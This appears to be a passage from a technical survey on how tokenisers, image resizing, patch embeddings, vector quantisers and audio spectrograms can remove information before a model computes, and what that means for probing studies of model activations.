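A researcher can also change how the text is split into tokens without adding any symbols. Most vocabularies contain single characters as well as words, so "cat" can enter the model as one token, as "c" and "at", or as three letters. All three decode to the same text, but the tokeniser produces only one of them, called the canonical tokenisation. Forcing another split is a cleaner test than inserting slashes, provided the model can still understand the text.

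Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on 20 benchmarks. They split the prompts into random smaller tokens or into single characters and gave them to three models without any further training. The models kept this share of their normal performance:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
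| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Llama 3.1 did better on some tasks when text was split differently from its canonical tokenisation. Splitting text into characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5% and at describing code from 68.6% to 82.9%. For sums with ten-digit numbers, the canonical tokenisation groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into characters does not always help with letter-level tasks, though. It lowered the same model's score from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, a benchmark that includes tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters.

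Models may tolerate these splits partly because they treat them as typing errors. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 a misspelled word and a correct but oddly split one, and asked which was misspelled. It did little better than guessing. It could still repeat more than 90% of oddly split words correctly, as could the version without instruction tuning (later training on requests and responses). But models without instruction tuning responded to oddly split prompts with nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models continue the apparent errors, while instruction-tuned models learn to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

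If a model produces garbled output after a researcher re-splits a text, it may still have recognised the words, and a probe on its activations may still work. A probe trained on normal text may fail on re-split text because the model treats the text as full of errors, so the researcher should train a new probe for each split.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the mechanism in three models. They gave each model text split into characters and compared the activation at every position with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, they recovered between 51.1% and 96.8% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

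To test whether the models use these recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. For each word, they took the direction w that represents it in the model's output layer and replaced each activation h over its letters with

h − (h · w)w

If w has length 1, this subtracts everything along the direction of w. Accuracy dropped sharply when the subtraction began in an early layer and continued through the later ones, but hardly changed when it began in later layers. Starting early also edits more layers, which could explain part of the difference. In a separate test, the models recovered fewer words when the letters of each word were blocked from exchanging information in the first five layers.

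The recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy different models lose when text is split into characters. On an easy science benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues found that early recovery is associated with smaller losses within a model family, but they could not explain the differences between families. Qwen may represent recovered words in a form that the paper's comparison with the embeddings cannot detect.

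Both studies are evidence against subword tokens being a strict bottleneck. Qwen keeps 90% of its performance when it receives single letters, which it could not do if it could use only the canonical pieces. The control is less conclusive when a probe fails on text split into characters in Llama-3.2-3B, because the small model may have failed to process the sentence as a whole. To check this, the researcher should run a second probe on the same re-split text for something the model represents easily, such as the topic.

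Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, argue that tokenisation is a more serious obstacle. They bracketed some words in news articles and asked open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, a noticeable share of the outputs contained what they call phantom edits, where the token IDs changed but the word stayed the same. In Gemma3-4B, about 72% of phantom edits swapped one token for one other, mostly between versions of a word with and without a leading space, which have separate entries in the vocabulary. They conclude that the models mistake a change of token for a change of word.

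The brackets could explain many of these cases more simply. A word that directly follows an opening bracket has no leading space. If the model keeps the word but drops the brackets, it has to write the version with a leading space, which the study counts as a phantom edit. This is a failure to follow the instruction, but it doesn't show that the model confused tokens with words.

Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens involved. Phantom edits fell to about 5% of outputs or less, and real replacements became more common. But a model that cannot write a word has to write something else, so this result fits either explanation. A stronger test would mark the words without changing the spaces around them. The duplicates matter for probing either way, because a probe trained on a word with a leading space may fail on the same word without one.

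### Models that differ only in their tokeniser

Re-splitting text cannot show what a model would have learned from different tokens, so researchers have to train matched models to find out. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models with about a billion parameters each, using a different widely used tokeniser for each model. The models share an architecture, a mixture of training data and a number of training steps. A token that appears in more than one vocabulary also starts with the same random embedding in each model that uses it.

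Altıntaş and colleagues tested how well the models answer simple questions when the text contains changes such as typing errors or missing accents. The average loss ranged from 17% of normal accuracy for TokenMonster, a tokeniser with only 32,000 entries learned from English text, to 27% for Tekken, which Mistral's models use. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%, so making the model larger helped only a little.

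One of their results shows that a model can perform well without preserving the detail in its input. When letters were replaced with decorative Unicode versions, the average model lost 53% of its accuracy, but the model with the XGLM tokeniser lost only 11%. XGLM's pipeline converts decorative letters to plain ones before it splits the text, so the model can read the questions easily but never receives the decoration. A probe for decorative letters would therefore have to fail on this model.

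The models are openly available, so a researcher could run the same probe on all fourteen. If it succeeds with some tokenisers and fails with others, the tokeniser is a likely cause. But each tokeniser has only one training run, so the researcher would need to know how much scores vary between runs. If the probe fails on all fourteen, the property may be too hard for models of this size to learn.

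The comparison also cannot show which part of the tokeniser is responsible. The fourteen tokenisers differ in vocabulary size, in how and from what text they learned their vocabulary, and in how they clean up the input. They also differ in how much text they fit into a token. Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokeniser ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text, which meant unequal numbers of training steps. The amount of text affected accuracy on normal questions but did not explain the differences in robustness.

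### Byte-level models

A byte-level model receives every letter of an English word as a separate token, so it does not have to learn spellings from patterns of use. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword models of up to three billion parameters. On CUTE, the byte model scored 99.6% and the subword model 76.4% at one billion parameters, and 99.9% and 80.8% at three billion.

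The gap is too large to dismiss, but the models differ in more than their input units. A subword covers about four bytes, so the byte model does roughly four times as much computation on the same text. It also received extra embeddings for short sequences of bytes and followed a different training schedule. When given equal computation, the subword models predicted text better, and running a subword model's layers four times closed most of the performance gap between subword and byte models with equal numbers of parameters. A probe may therefore succeed only on the byte model because of the extra computation.

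Some byte models combine letters into word-sized units in their middle layers to save computation. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compares byte models with different internal designs, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the units themselves. It reports that using more word-level layers lowered scores on tests of letters, and that a model with bytes throughout did best on those tests. No design was clearly best on general benchmarks.

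Plain byte models also group letters. When Wang and colleagues had their model copy a string of words without spaces, the middle layers drew mainly on a few positions near the ends of words. Averaging the activations over groups of about four bytes in seven of the later layers, without retraining, barely changed performance. So a researcher who probes a byte model at an arbitrary letter could get a negative result because the model has gathered the relevant information at the end of the word.

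Comparing models at the same layer number can also mislead. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a finding that the byte-level model ByT5 needs more layers than its subword counterpart, mT5, to encode the forms of words. In Liao and Shi's rhyme test, the larger ByT5 model scored 81.0% two fifths of the way through its layers and 66.3% in the last layer. A fair comparison therefore requires probing every layer of both models instead of matching layers by number.

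Researchers also have to compare models on the same stretch of text. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) trained a byte model and a BPE model of equal width and depth on the same bytes in the same order. On computer code, the BPE model needed 0.600 bits per byte when both models had the same preceding text, clearly fewer than the byte model. When the test windows were longer than any it had trained on, it needed 0.843 and appeared to do worse than the byte model.

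*Bolmo* (2025) describes how to convert existing subword models with one and seven billion parameters into byte-level models, which avoids training from scratch. The comparison then takes less compute, but the converted model inherits weights trained on subwords. If a probe detects a property in the converted model, that property may date from before the conversion.

### Output tokens can hide a property too

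When a language model learns from a text, each token is first a target to predict and then part of the input. Changing the tokeniser between matched models therefore changes both the targets and the inputs. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated the two in an experiment on addition in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

They trained small four-layer transformers to add two numbers of up to three digits. In some models, each number being added was a single token, and in others each digit was a separate token. They made the same choice independently for the answer, which gave four combinations, and trained ten models for each combination and training setting. They wrote all numbers with the units digit first, so that each digit of the answer depended only on digits the model had already received or written. For 347 + 285 = 632, a model that writes digit by digit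 produces 2, then 3, then 6.

Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer begins, to predict each of its three digits. They used the five most accurate models of each kind:

| Tokens in the sum | Tokens in the answer | Correct answers | Digits readable at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units only |
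| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

When the model output the answer one digit at a time, probes on the last layer scored 11% or 12% for the tens digit, where guessing gives 10%, and 10% or 18% for the hundreds digit. How the sum itself was tokenised made little difference. When the answer was a single token, the model had to compute all three digits at once, and probes could decode them.

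Tokenisation caused the probe's negative result without removing anything from the input. The two numbers determine their sum, so the input ceiling for every digit is 100%. The model can also compute the tens and hundreds digits, since it writes them correctly one and two steps later. It has not made them readable at the equals sign because training does not require it to. The researcher can check this by moving the probe to the step just before the model writes the tens digit. A linear probe must be able to read that digit from the final activation there, because the model's own output layer is linear.

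More powerful probes with a hidden layer gave broadly the same result at the equals sign. In one kind of model, they scored above chance on later digits in the middle layers but not in the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that these probes were partly doing the addition themselves.

A second version of the experiment shows that training can make a later digit readable even without rewarding it directly. With the numbers in their usual order, the model has to write the 6 of 632 first. To get a 6 instead of a 5, it must detect that the tens add up to more than nine. Probes for the second digit scored 29% when the input was given as digits and 69% when it was given as whole numbers, and probes for the third digit scored 13% and 56%. The finding that input format makes little difference therefore holds only where the task requires no looking ahead.

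The experiment also limits what we can conclude from controls that don't retrain the model. Slashes and forced splits change the input, but the model's weights were still trained on the old output tokens. If those tokens are the reason a digit is unreadable, re-splitting the prompt may not make it readable. Zheng and colleagues' large gain from regrouping digits does not contradict this, because they changed the input of a model already trained on one grouping, while Baeumel and colleagues trained a separate model for each grouping.

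Some evidence suggests that output units matter beyond addition. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) trained a byte-level model to predict whole subwords. At the scale tested, this was a worse training objective than predicting the next byte. However, large language models use one tokeniser for both input and output, so separating the effects of input and output units requires retraining. Baeumel and colleagues do not claim to know how large the effect of output units is in such models.

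Readers often cannot tell whether tokenisation affected a result. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numbers and mathematics from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 (about 9%) reported how the models split numbers. Another 83 (69%) compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning it. Of the rest, 20 used only models that split numbers the same way, and six used models whose tokenisers Baeumel and colleagues could not determine. They found the papers by searching for words in titles. Some of the comparisons might come out the same with matched tokenisers.

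The omission could easily change a probing study's conclusion. Llama 3 encodes a three-digit number as one token, while Qwen 2 encodes it as three. A probe at the equals sign could therefore find the last digit of a sum in Llama 3 but not in Qwen 2, even if the two models are equally good at addition.

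## Images: resizing, patches and discrete codes

Unlike an exact text tokeniser, which loses nothing, most image pipelines discard data before the model starts to compute. They shrink large pictures, cut them into patches and turn each patch into a vector. Some then replace each vector with a code from a finite list. A researcher can often calculate how much data each step removes, and the amount varies widely between models and even between settings of one model.

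### Resizing and tiling

Commercial services shrink large images to limit processing costs. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude models process an image in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which is one visual token. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while older models accept 1,568 of each. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the service picks the largest size that keeps the image's proportions and satisfies both limits, then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28. The token limit is usually the stricter one. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, which is within the older models' pixel limit, but it would need 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307.

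OpenAI divides images into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models and lets the user choose a level of detail. For gpt-6-astra, the "low" setting shrinks an image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, and "high" shrinks it to at most 2,500 blocks. The default setting keeps the original size unless a side is longer than 65,535 pixels. For GPT-5.1, the service instead fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, shrinks its shorter side to 768 pixels and covers the result with tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. As long as the tiles cover the whole image, any loss comes from the shrinking.

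These rules determine what happens to the footnote from the earlier example, a digit about 20 pixels tall on an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch:

| Model and setting | Size of the page after resizing | Height of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra, default | 2,480 × 3,508 | 20 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,623 × 2,296 | 13 pixels |
| gpt-6-astra, high | 1,334 × 1,888 | 11 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 924 × 1,307 | 7.5 pixels |
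| GPT-5.1, high | 768 × 1,086 | 6 pixels |
| gpt-6-astra, low | 362 × 512 | 3 pixels |

Most models in the *Hawkeye* study could read clean digital text down to about 5 pixels, so the digit is probably illegible in the last row and borderline in the two above it. The same model appears at the top and bottom of the table, so readers can't judge whether the digit was legible if a report gives only the model's name.

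Google's *Media resolution* gives the limits for Gemini 4 in tokens, from 280 to 2,240 per image with a default of 1,120. It does not give the pixel dimensions needed to work out the height of the digit. For PDF files, several settings also give the model the text stored in the file. A footnote can then reach the model as text even if it is illegible in the page image, so a researcher who sends a PDF instead of a scan may be testing a different pipeline without realising it.

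Shrinking an image is linear, apart from rounding, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. On an older Claude model, the page goes from 8.7 million pixels to 1.2 million. So in each colour channel, at least 7.5 million of the 8.7 million independent ways the scan could vary have no effect on the smaller image.

Shrinking an image removes its finest patterns. If software halves an image by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, then vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard, all one pixel wide, turn into the same flat grey. No decoder can recover which of the three the original contained. More generally, a shrunken image cannot represent a pattern that repeats more than once every two of its pixels. For the page on an older Claude model, this limit is about 0.45 millimetres on paper. The dots of a magazine photograph printed at 150 lines per inch repeat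 every 0.17 millimetres, so the pipeline removes them if it smooths the image properly before shrinking it. If it doesn't, the dots may leave false, coarser patterns. The footnote digit is 1.7 millimetres tall, so its overall shape survives, though its finest strokes may blur together.

Some information is lost for reasons other than resolution. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not receive an image's metadata, which often records the camera and the date. A probe can identify the camera model only if the pixels contain evidence of it. Anthropic also uses only the first frame of an animation, so two animations with the same first frame give the model identical input.

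A researcher can prevent silent shrinking by using an Anthropic setting that rejects an oversized image with an error instead of resizing it. At its default setting, gpt-6-astra rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 blocks. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which would need 35,344 blocks. These errors are helpful because the researcher then has to choose how to crop or shrink the image.

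### Patches and null spaces

After resizing, a vision transformer cuts the image into patches. It writes the colour values of each patch as one long list x and multiplies the list by a matrix W that it learned in training:

e = Wx + b

The result e is the patch embedding. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that the network processes the 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 patch as one token, so no later layer receives the pixels separately.

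Whether this step loses information depends on the size and rank of W. For example, if a patch has two pixels and W maps them to their sum, the patches (2, 8) and (5, 5) both give 10. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to a patch leaves the sum unchanged, and these multiples form the null space of W.

A real patch of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. If the embedding has 768 entries, W can preserve at most 768 independent directions, so its null space has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has only 768 values, which fit into an embedding of 1,024 entries with room to spare. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured the null spaces of trained models:

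| Model | Patch | Values per patch | Embedding entries | Null-space dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-Small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-Small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-Base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-Base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-Base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| ViT-Large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
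| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

The entry for ViT-Base with 16 by 16 patches is 2 because training left two directions that the matrix maps to zero. The matrix is square and could have been invertible, so the number of such directions is worth measuring.

Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by combining null-space directions into a noise pattern and adding it to a photograph. The noise was plainly visible, but the model's predictions for the clean and noisy pictures were identical. The same noise would leave the predictions for any photograph unchanged, because the null space depends only on the matrix. Since the embeddings do not change, neither does anything the model computes from them, so a probe for that noise would fail at every layer.

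Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding the noise to whole numbers generally moves it slightly out of the null space. A 32 by 32 patch takes up 24,576 bits in such a file. An embedding of 768 entries holds 12,288 bits at 16 bits per entry, so some different patches must share an embedding. At 32 bits per entry, the embedding also holds 24,576 bits, so counting bits no longer proves that any patches do. Patches that differ almost entirely along the null space would still get nearly identical embeddings, which a decoder would struggle to tell apart.

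### Detail smaller than a patch

People often claim that a vision transformer loses any detail smaller than a patch. *IH-ViT* (2023), a study of defects in computer chips, states that flattening each patch from two dimensions to one loses the position information inside it. *PPT Fusion* (2021) says the network ignores the fine-grained information in a patch's pixels.

Flattening a patch into a list preserves the position of each pixel. The pixel in the third row and fifth column, for example, always lands at the same point in the list, where it has its own weights in the patch embedding matrix W. In ViT-Large with 16 by 16 patches, W has no null space, so every pixel's value and position can be recovered from the embedding. If a probe on that model fails to detect small scratches on a chip, information lost in the patch layer cannot be the reason.

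*IH-ViT* reports better results when it replaces the single matrix multiplication with convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step. A convolution has the layout of the pixels built in, whereas a plain matrix has to learn from data which pixels are neighbours. The original design kept the fine detail, but the better results may mean that the detail was hard to use.

*Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) makes the claim more carefully. It derives the loss from the condition that the embedding has fewer entries than the patch has values. Among the models Liu and colleagues measured, all three with patches of 32 by 32 pixels meet this condition, but only two of the five with patches of 16 by 16 pixels or smaller do.

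Even then, a null space removes particular combinations of pixel values, not everything below a certain size. Suppose a 32 by 32 patch contains the whole footnote digit, and let d be the list of pixel differences between the patch with an 8 and the same patch with a 3. The two embeddings are identical only if Wd = 0, meaning d lies entirely within the null space. If the null space of ViT-Base with 32 by 32 patches pointed in random directions, a quarter of d's squared length would fall outside it on average, and the two embeddings would differ. The null space of a trained matrix is not random, so the researcher should compute Wd, which takes one matrix multiplication per pair.

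Even if W has no null space, it can shrink some patterns almost to nothing, and rounding in later layers may then erase them. Checking the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks each direction, shows whether this shrinking occurs.

This analysis requires the embedding matrix. The guides from OpenAI and Anthropic do not give the embedding width, and the blocks they use for billing may not match the network's patches. In most Gemma 4 models, for example, one token covers nine of the encoder's patches. In the encoder-free Gemma 4, a block of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 values, so the single matrix that embeds it has a null space if the embedding has fewer entries than that.

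Closed models can be studied only through their behaviour, which is harder to interpret. In *GPT-5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reported that GPT-5.2 described a checkerboard aligned with its patches as completely black, while GPT-5.1 described it correctly. The cause could be a null space in the embedding that discards a patch's overall brightness, or a fault elsewhere in the service. Shifting the checkerboard by half a patch and asking again would at least show whether the alignment mattered.

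### Quantisers and bit budgets

Some models turn images into discrete codes, so that a language model can handle pictures and words in the same way. In vector quantisation (VQ), the quantiser compares the vector z for a patch with every entry c of a codebook and chooses the nearest:

k = the j that minimises ‖z − cⱼ‖²

The language model receives only the number k. With C entries in the codebook, k can carry at most log₂ C bits, so a codebook of 16,384 entries limits k to 14 bits.

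Doubling the size of a codebook adds only one bit to each code, so enlarging it is an inefficient way to get more bits. Large codebooks are also hard to train because the quantiser may use only a small part of them, which is called codebook collapse. Designers therefore combine several codebooks, in one of two main ways.

Residual vector quantisation (RVQ) encodes a vector in stages, and each stage after the first encodes the error left by the one before. Suppose the vector is a single number, 7.1, and the first codebook contains 0, 4, 8 and 12. The nearest entry is 8, which leaves an error of −0.9. If the second codebook contains −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the nearest entry to that error is −0.5. The two entries add up to 7.5, which leaves an error of −0.4.

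Product quantisation (PQ) splits the vector into pieces and gives each piece its own codebook. For the vector (7.1, 2.2), one codebook would encode 7.1 and another would independently encode 2.2.

With L codebooks of C entries each, the bit budget for one patch is

bits = L log₂ C

Eight codebooks of 16,384 entries provide at most 112 bits per token, and fewer if the quantiser uses some entries much more often than others. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) defines the corresponding budget for a whole image as the bits per token multiplied by the number of tokens.

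A 16 by 16 colour patch takes up 6,144 bits as raw pixels, while its code has only 14. The loss of useful information is smaller than these figures suggest, because neighbouring pixels are mostly alike and much of the remaining variation is noise. The total for the whole image is also often more relevant than the figure for one patch. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 such patches, which at 14 bits each provide about 57,000 bits, enough in principle for 7,000 characters at one byte each. If a vision encoder mixes information between patches before quantising, the code for one patch can also carry information about its neighbours. The bit count of a single patch can then prove that a property is absent only if no other code could carry it.

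### Chameleon and the loss of text

Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, was an early attempt to process text and images as one stream of tokens. Its tokeniser turned a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192 entries, or 13 bits per code. Its developers acknowledged that the tokeniser reconstructed text-heavy images poorly and that this capped the model's ability to read.

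Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *VTBench*, measured the problem by testing image tokenisers without the models built on them. They converted each image into codes and back, had the vision-language model Gemma 3 read the text in the original and in the reconstruction, and counted the differences. The images were 100 posters for invented films, 100 rendered abstracts of scientific papers, and translations of the abstracts into four languages with non-Latin scripts. These are the character error rates for some of the tokenisers (a rate can exceed 100% when the reader adds characters that are not there):

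| Tokeniser | Image side | Posters | English abstracts | Chinese abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro | 384 | 66% | 106% | 154% |
| Chameleon | 512 | 58% | 72% | 197% |
| VAR-512 | 512 | 19% | 13% | 84% |
| BSQ-ViT | 256 | 11% | 5% | 79% |
| Infinity-d64 | 1,024 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| FLUX.1-dev (continuous) | 1,024 | 5% | 0.2% | 12% |
| SD3.5L (continuous) | 1,024 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 10% |

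The tokenisers work at different image sizes, so the table mixes the effects of resizing and quantising. But resizing cannot be the main reason for Chameleon's errors, because BSQ-ViT did far better on images with half the side length. Quantising does not have to destroy text, since Infinity-d64 uses discrete codes and roughly matched the continuous FLUX.1-dev on posters and English abstracts.

Chameleon's 1,024 codes provide about 13,300 bits, which is enough to store an abstract of 1,500 characters. The text needs 12,000 bits at one byte per character, and much less with efficient coding, so the bit count alone did not make failure inevitable. The tokeniser used its bits for other things, and its decoder may also have missed some of the information in the codes. More bits do not always improve text reconstruction. MaskBiT's 18-bit version reconstructed pictures better than its 16-bit version,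 but its error rate on the posters was higher, at 79% compared with 73%.

Some of the errors come from the reader. FLUX.1-dev reconstructed the Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean pages so accurately that pixel values were typically off by less than one level out of 255, but Gemma 3 still read 12% of the Chinese characters differently. Small differences between tokenisers in that column therefore mean little. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with other readers and found the same overall pattern.

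### Reconstruction error and meaning

Chameleon's history encouraged the view that discrete codes must lose meaning because they cannot reproduce the original vectors exactly. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* They quantised features from Qwen3-VL's vision encoder in different ways, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each set of codes, and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks covering photographs, charts, documents and mathematics.

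One of their experiments used an RVQ quantiser with eight codebooks but passed on only every other code. Each codebook had 16,384 entries:

| Codes given to the language model | Bits per patch | Reconstruction error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One codebook (VQ) | 14 | 0.027 | 51.2 |
| RVQ, codebooks 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 56 | 0.246 | 60.7 |
| RVQ, codebooks 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 56 | 0.028 | 59.3 |
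| RVQ, all eight codebooks | 112 | 0.016 | 64.0 |

The second row leaves out the first codebook, which captures the coarse part of each feature. Its reconstruction error is nine times that of plain VQ, but its score is 9.5 points higher. This comparison is not quite fair because plain VQ had a quarter of the bits. The second and third rows are a better comparison because they use the same number of bits, and there the codes with nearly nine times the error scored slightly higher.

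The language model receives the code numbers and learns a new embedding for each one in training. It never uses the vectors in the codebook. Adding 100 to every number in the codebook after the quantiser had chosen its codes would make the reconstruction error enormous, but the codes and the information in them would stay the same.

Squared error also gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a feature vector has two entries, one for brightness, which varies between −10 and 10, and one for whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, which is either −0.1 or 0.1. A quantiser that keeps the brightness exactly and sets the digit entry to 0 has a squared error of 0.01, while one that keeps the digit entry and sets the brightness to 0 has a squared error of up to 100. Anyone who chose between them by average reconstruction error would normally pick the first, which can't distinguish a 3 from an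 8.

Fang and colleagues seem to disagree, since they argue that minimising this error should be a quantiser's main goal. They found that the error predicts the quality of reconstructed images better than the share of the codebook in use does. But they want to reconstruct images, while Zou and colleagues want to answer questions about them. Fang and colleagues also insist that such comparisons use the same features and the same number of bits. Multiplying all the features and codebook entries by three, for example, raises the squared error ninefold without changing the codes.

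### Adding more codebooks

Zou and colleagues next varied the number of codebooks, again with 16,384 entries in each. The unquantised features scored 64.6.

| Codebooks | Bits per patch | RVQ | PQ | FVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59.8 | 57.5 | – |
| 4 | 56 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 8 | 112 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 224 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

As codebooks are added, RVQ and PQ improve quickly at first, then hardly at all. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the later codebooks having little left to encode. In RVQ, each new stage encodes a smaller error, and in PQ, each codebook covers a narrower slice of the feature.

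Their alternative, factorised vector quantisation (FVQ), gives every codebook a view of the whole feature. It multiplies the feature z by a different fixed matrix for each codebook and quantises each result separately. The matrices, stacked into one tall matrix A, satisfy

AᵀA = ρI

where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a constant. Multiplying the stacked views by Aᵀ and dividing by ρ therefore returns z exactly, so the views together lose nothing before quantisation. Adding a codebook adds another view of the same width instead of dividing the feature further.

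FVQ had no advantage with four or eight codebooks. It scored higher only with sixteen, where it also beat the unquantised features. The margins are small, and Zou and colleagues report one score per setting, so another training run could change the ranking at the top of the table. The rise from 51.2 with one codebook to about 64 with eight is far too large to be explained by variation between training runs. With two other vision encoders, going from plain VQ to FVQ with eight codebooks also raised the average, from 38.7 to 61.1 and from 44.7 to 53.9.

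Factors other than the bit budget also matter. SimVQ, which also uses a single codebook, has the same 14 bits as plain VQ but scored only 41.9.

### What benchmark scores can establish

The quantiser computes its codes from the unquantised features, so by the data-processing inequality the codes cannot contain more information than the features. Yet FVQ scored 65.3 and the features scored 64.6. A benchmark score therefore depends on what one model learned to extract from its input after one course of training, which is closer to usable information than to the total information in the input.

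An equal benchmark score does not establish that the codes lost nothing. Zou and colleagues call a representation semantically lossless if it provides what is needed to answer any question about the image, but the eight benchmarks contain only a sample of such questions. None of them tests paper texture or print patterns, so a quantiser could delete these without lowering the average. Averages can also hide small losses in areas the benchmarks do test. With sixteen codebooks, FVQ scored higher than the unquantised features on documents and charts, but on OCRBench, which tests reading text, it scored 663 out of 1,000 and the unquantised features scored 676.

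High scores are much better evidence of what the codes contain, provided that the model could not have guessed the answers. Zou and colleagues trained a larger FVQ model, with eight billion parameters, on far more data. It scored 95.4 on DocVQA, which asks about the text of scanned documents. Qwen3-VL-8B, which uses continuous features, scored 96.1, and Emu3-Chat, an earlier model with discrete codes, scored 76.3. The models also differ in training data, so the comparison does not isolate the quantiser's effect. But the FVQ model could hardly have scored so high if its codes had lost most of the text. Discrete codes are therefore no longer a good explanation for a model's failure to read text in images.

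A low score, like a failed probe, can have several causes. The small model scored 68.2 on DocVQA with one codebook, and its errors could come from text lost in quantisation, too little training or a weak language model. A survival test with random printed digits can show whether quantisation is the cause, if the researcher trains the same decoder on the codes and on the unquantised features. If the decoder can read the digits from the features and from 224-bit codes but not from 14-bit codes, the small bit budget is the likely cause. A probe for the digits in a language model that receives the 14-bit codes would then probably fail, whatever that model had learned.

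## Audio: spectrograms, codecs and speech units

Audio pipelines use quantisers too, but they begin to lose information earlier, in fixed, unlearned steps. Most speech models resample the recording and convert it into a spectrogram, while others turn the sound into discrete codes. Tone of voice is a good test of both designs, because a model can transcribe a whispered sentence correctly and still fail to detect the whisper.

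### Sampling and spectrograms

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, is a useful example because its settings are public and many other speech models reuse its encoder. Whisper resamples every recording to 16,000 samples a second, which leaves only frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The pitch of a speaking voice, usually about 80 to 400 hertz, is far below that limit, but resampling removes the highest frequencies of sounds such as "s" and cymbals, along with some traces of the recording equipment. If an engineer filters out everything above 10,000 hertz from one copy of a recording, that copy and the original are practically the same input after resampling, so a probe could not reliably tell them apart.

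Whisper then computes a spectrogram:

1. It cuts the sound into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) and starts a new window every 10 milliseconds.
2. A Fourier transform splits each window into waves at 201 frequencies, 40 hertz apart.
3. Whisper keeps the energy of each wave and drops its phase, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave starts.
4. It adds up the energies in 80 overlapping bands (128 in the latest large models) and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates how people judge differences in pitch.

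Dropping the phase can give different waveforms identical spectrograms. For example, multiplying every sample by −1 turns the sound wave upside down but leaves the energies unchanged. People cannot normally hear this difference either. The energies still partly constrain the phase, because each sample falls into two or three windows and only some phases fit the energies in all of them.

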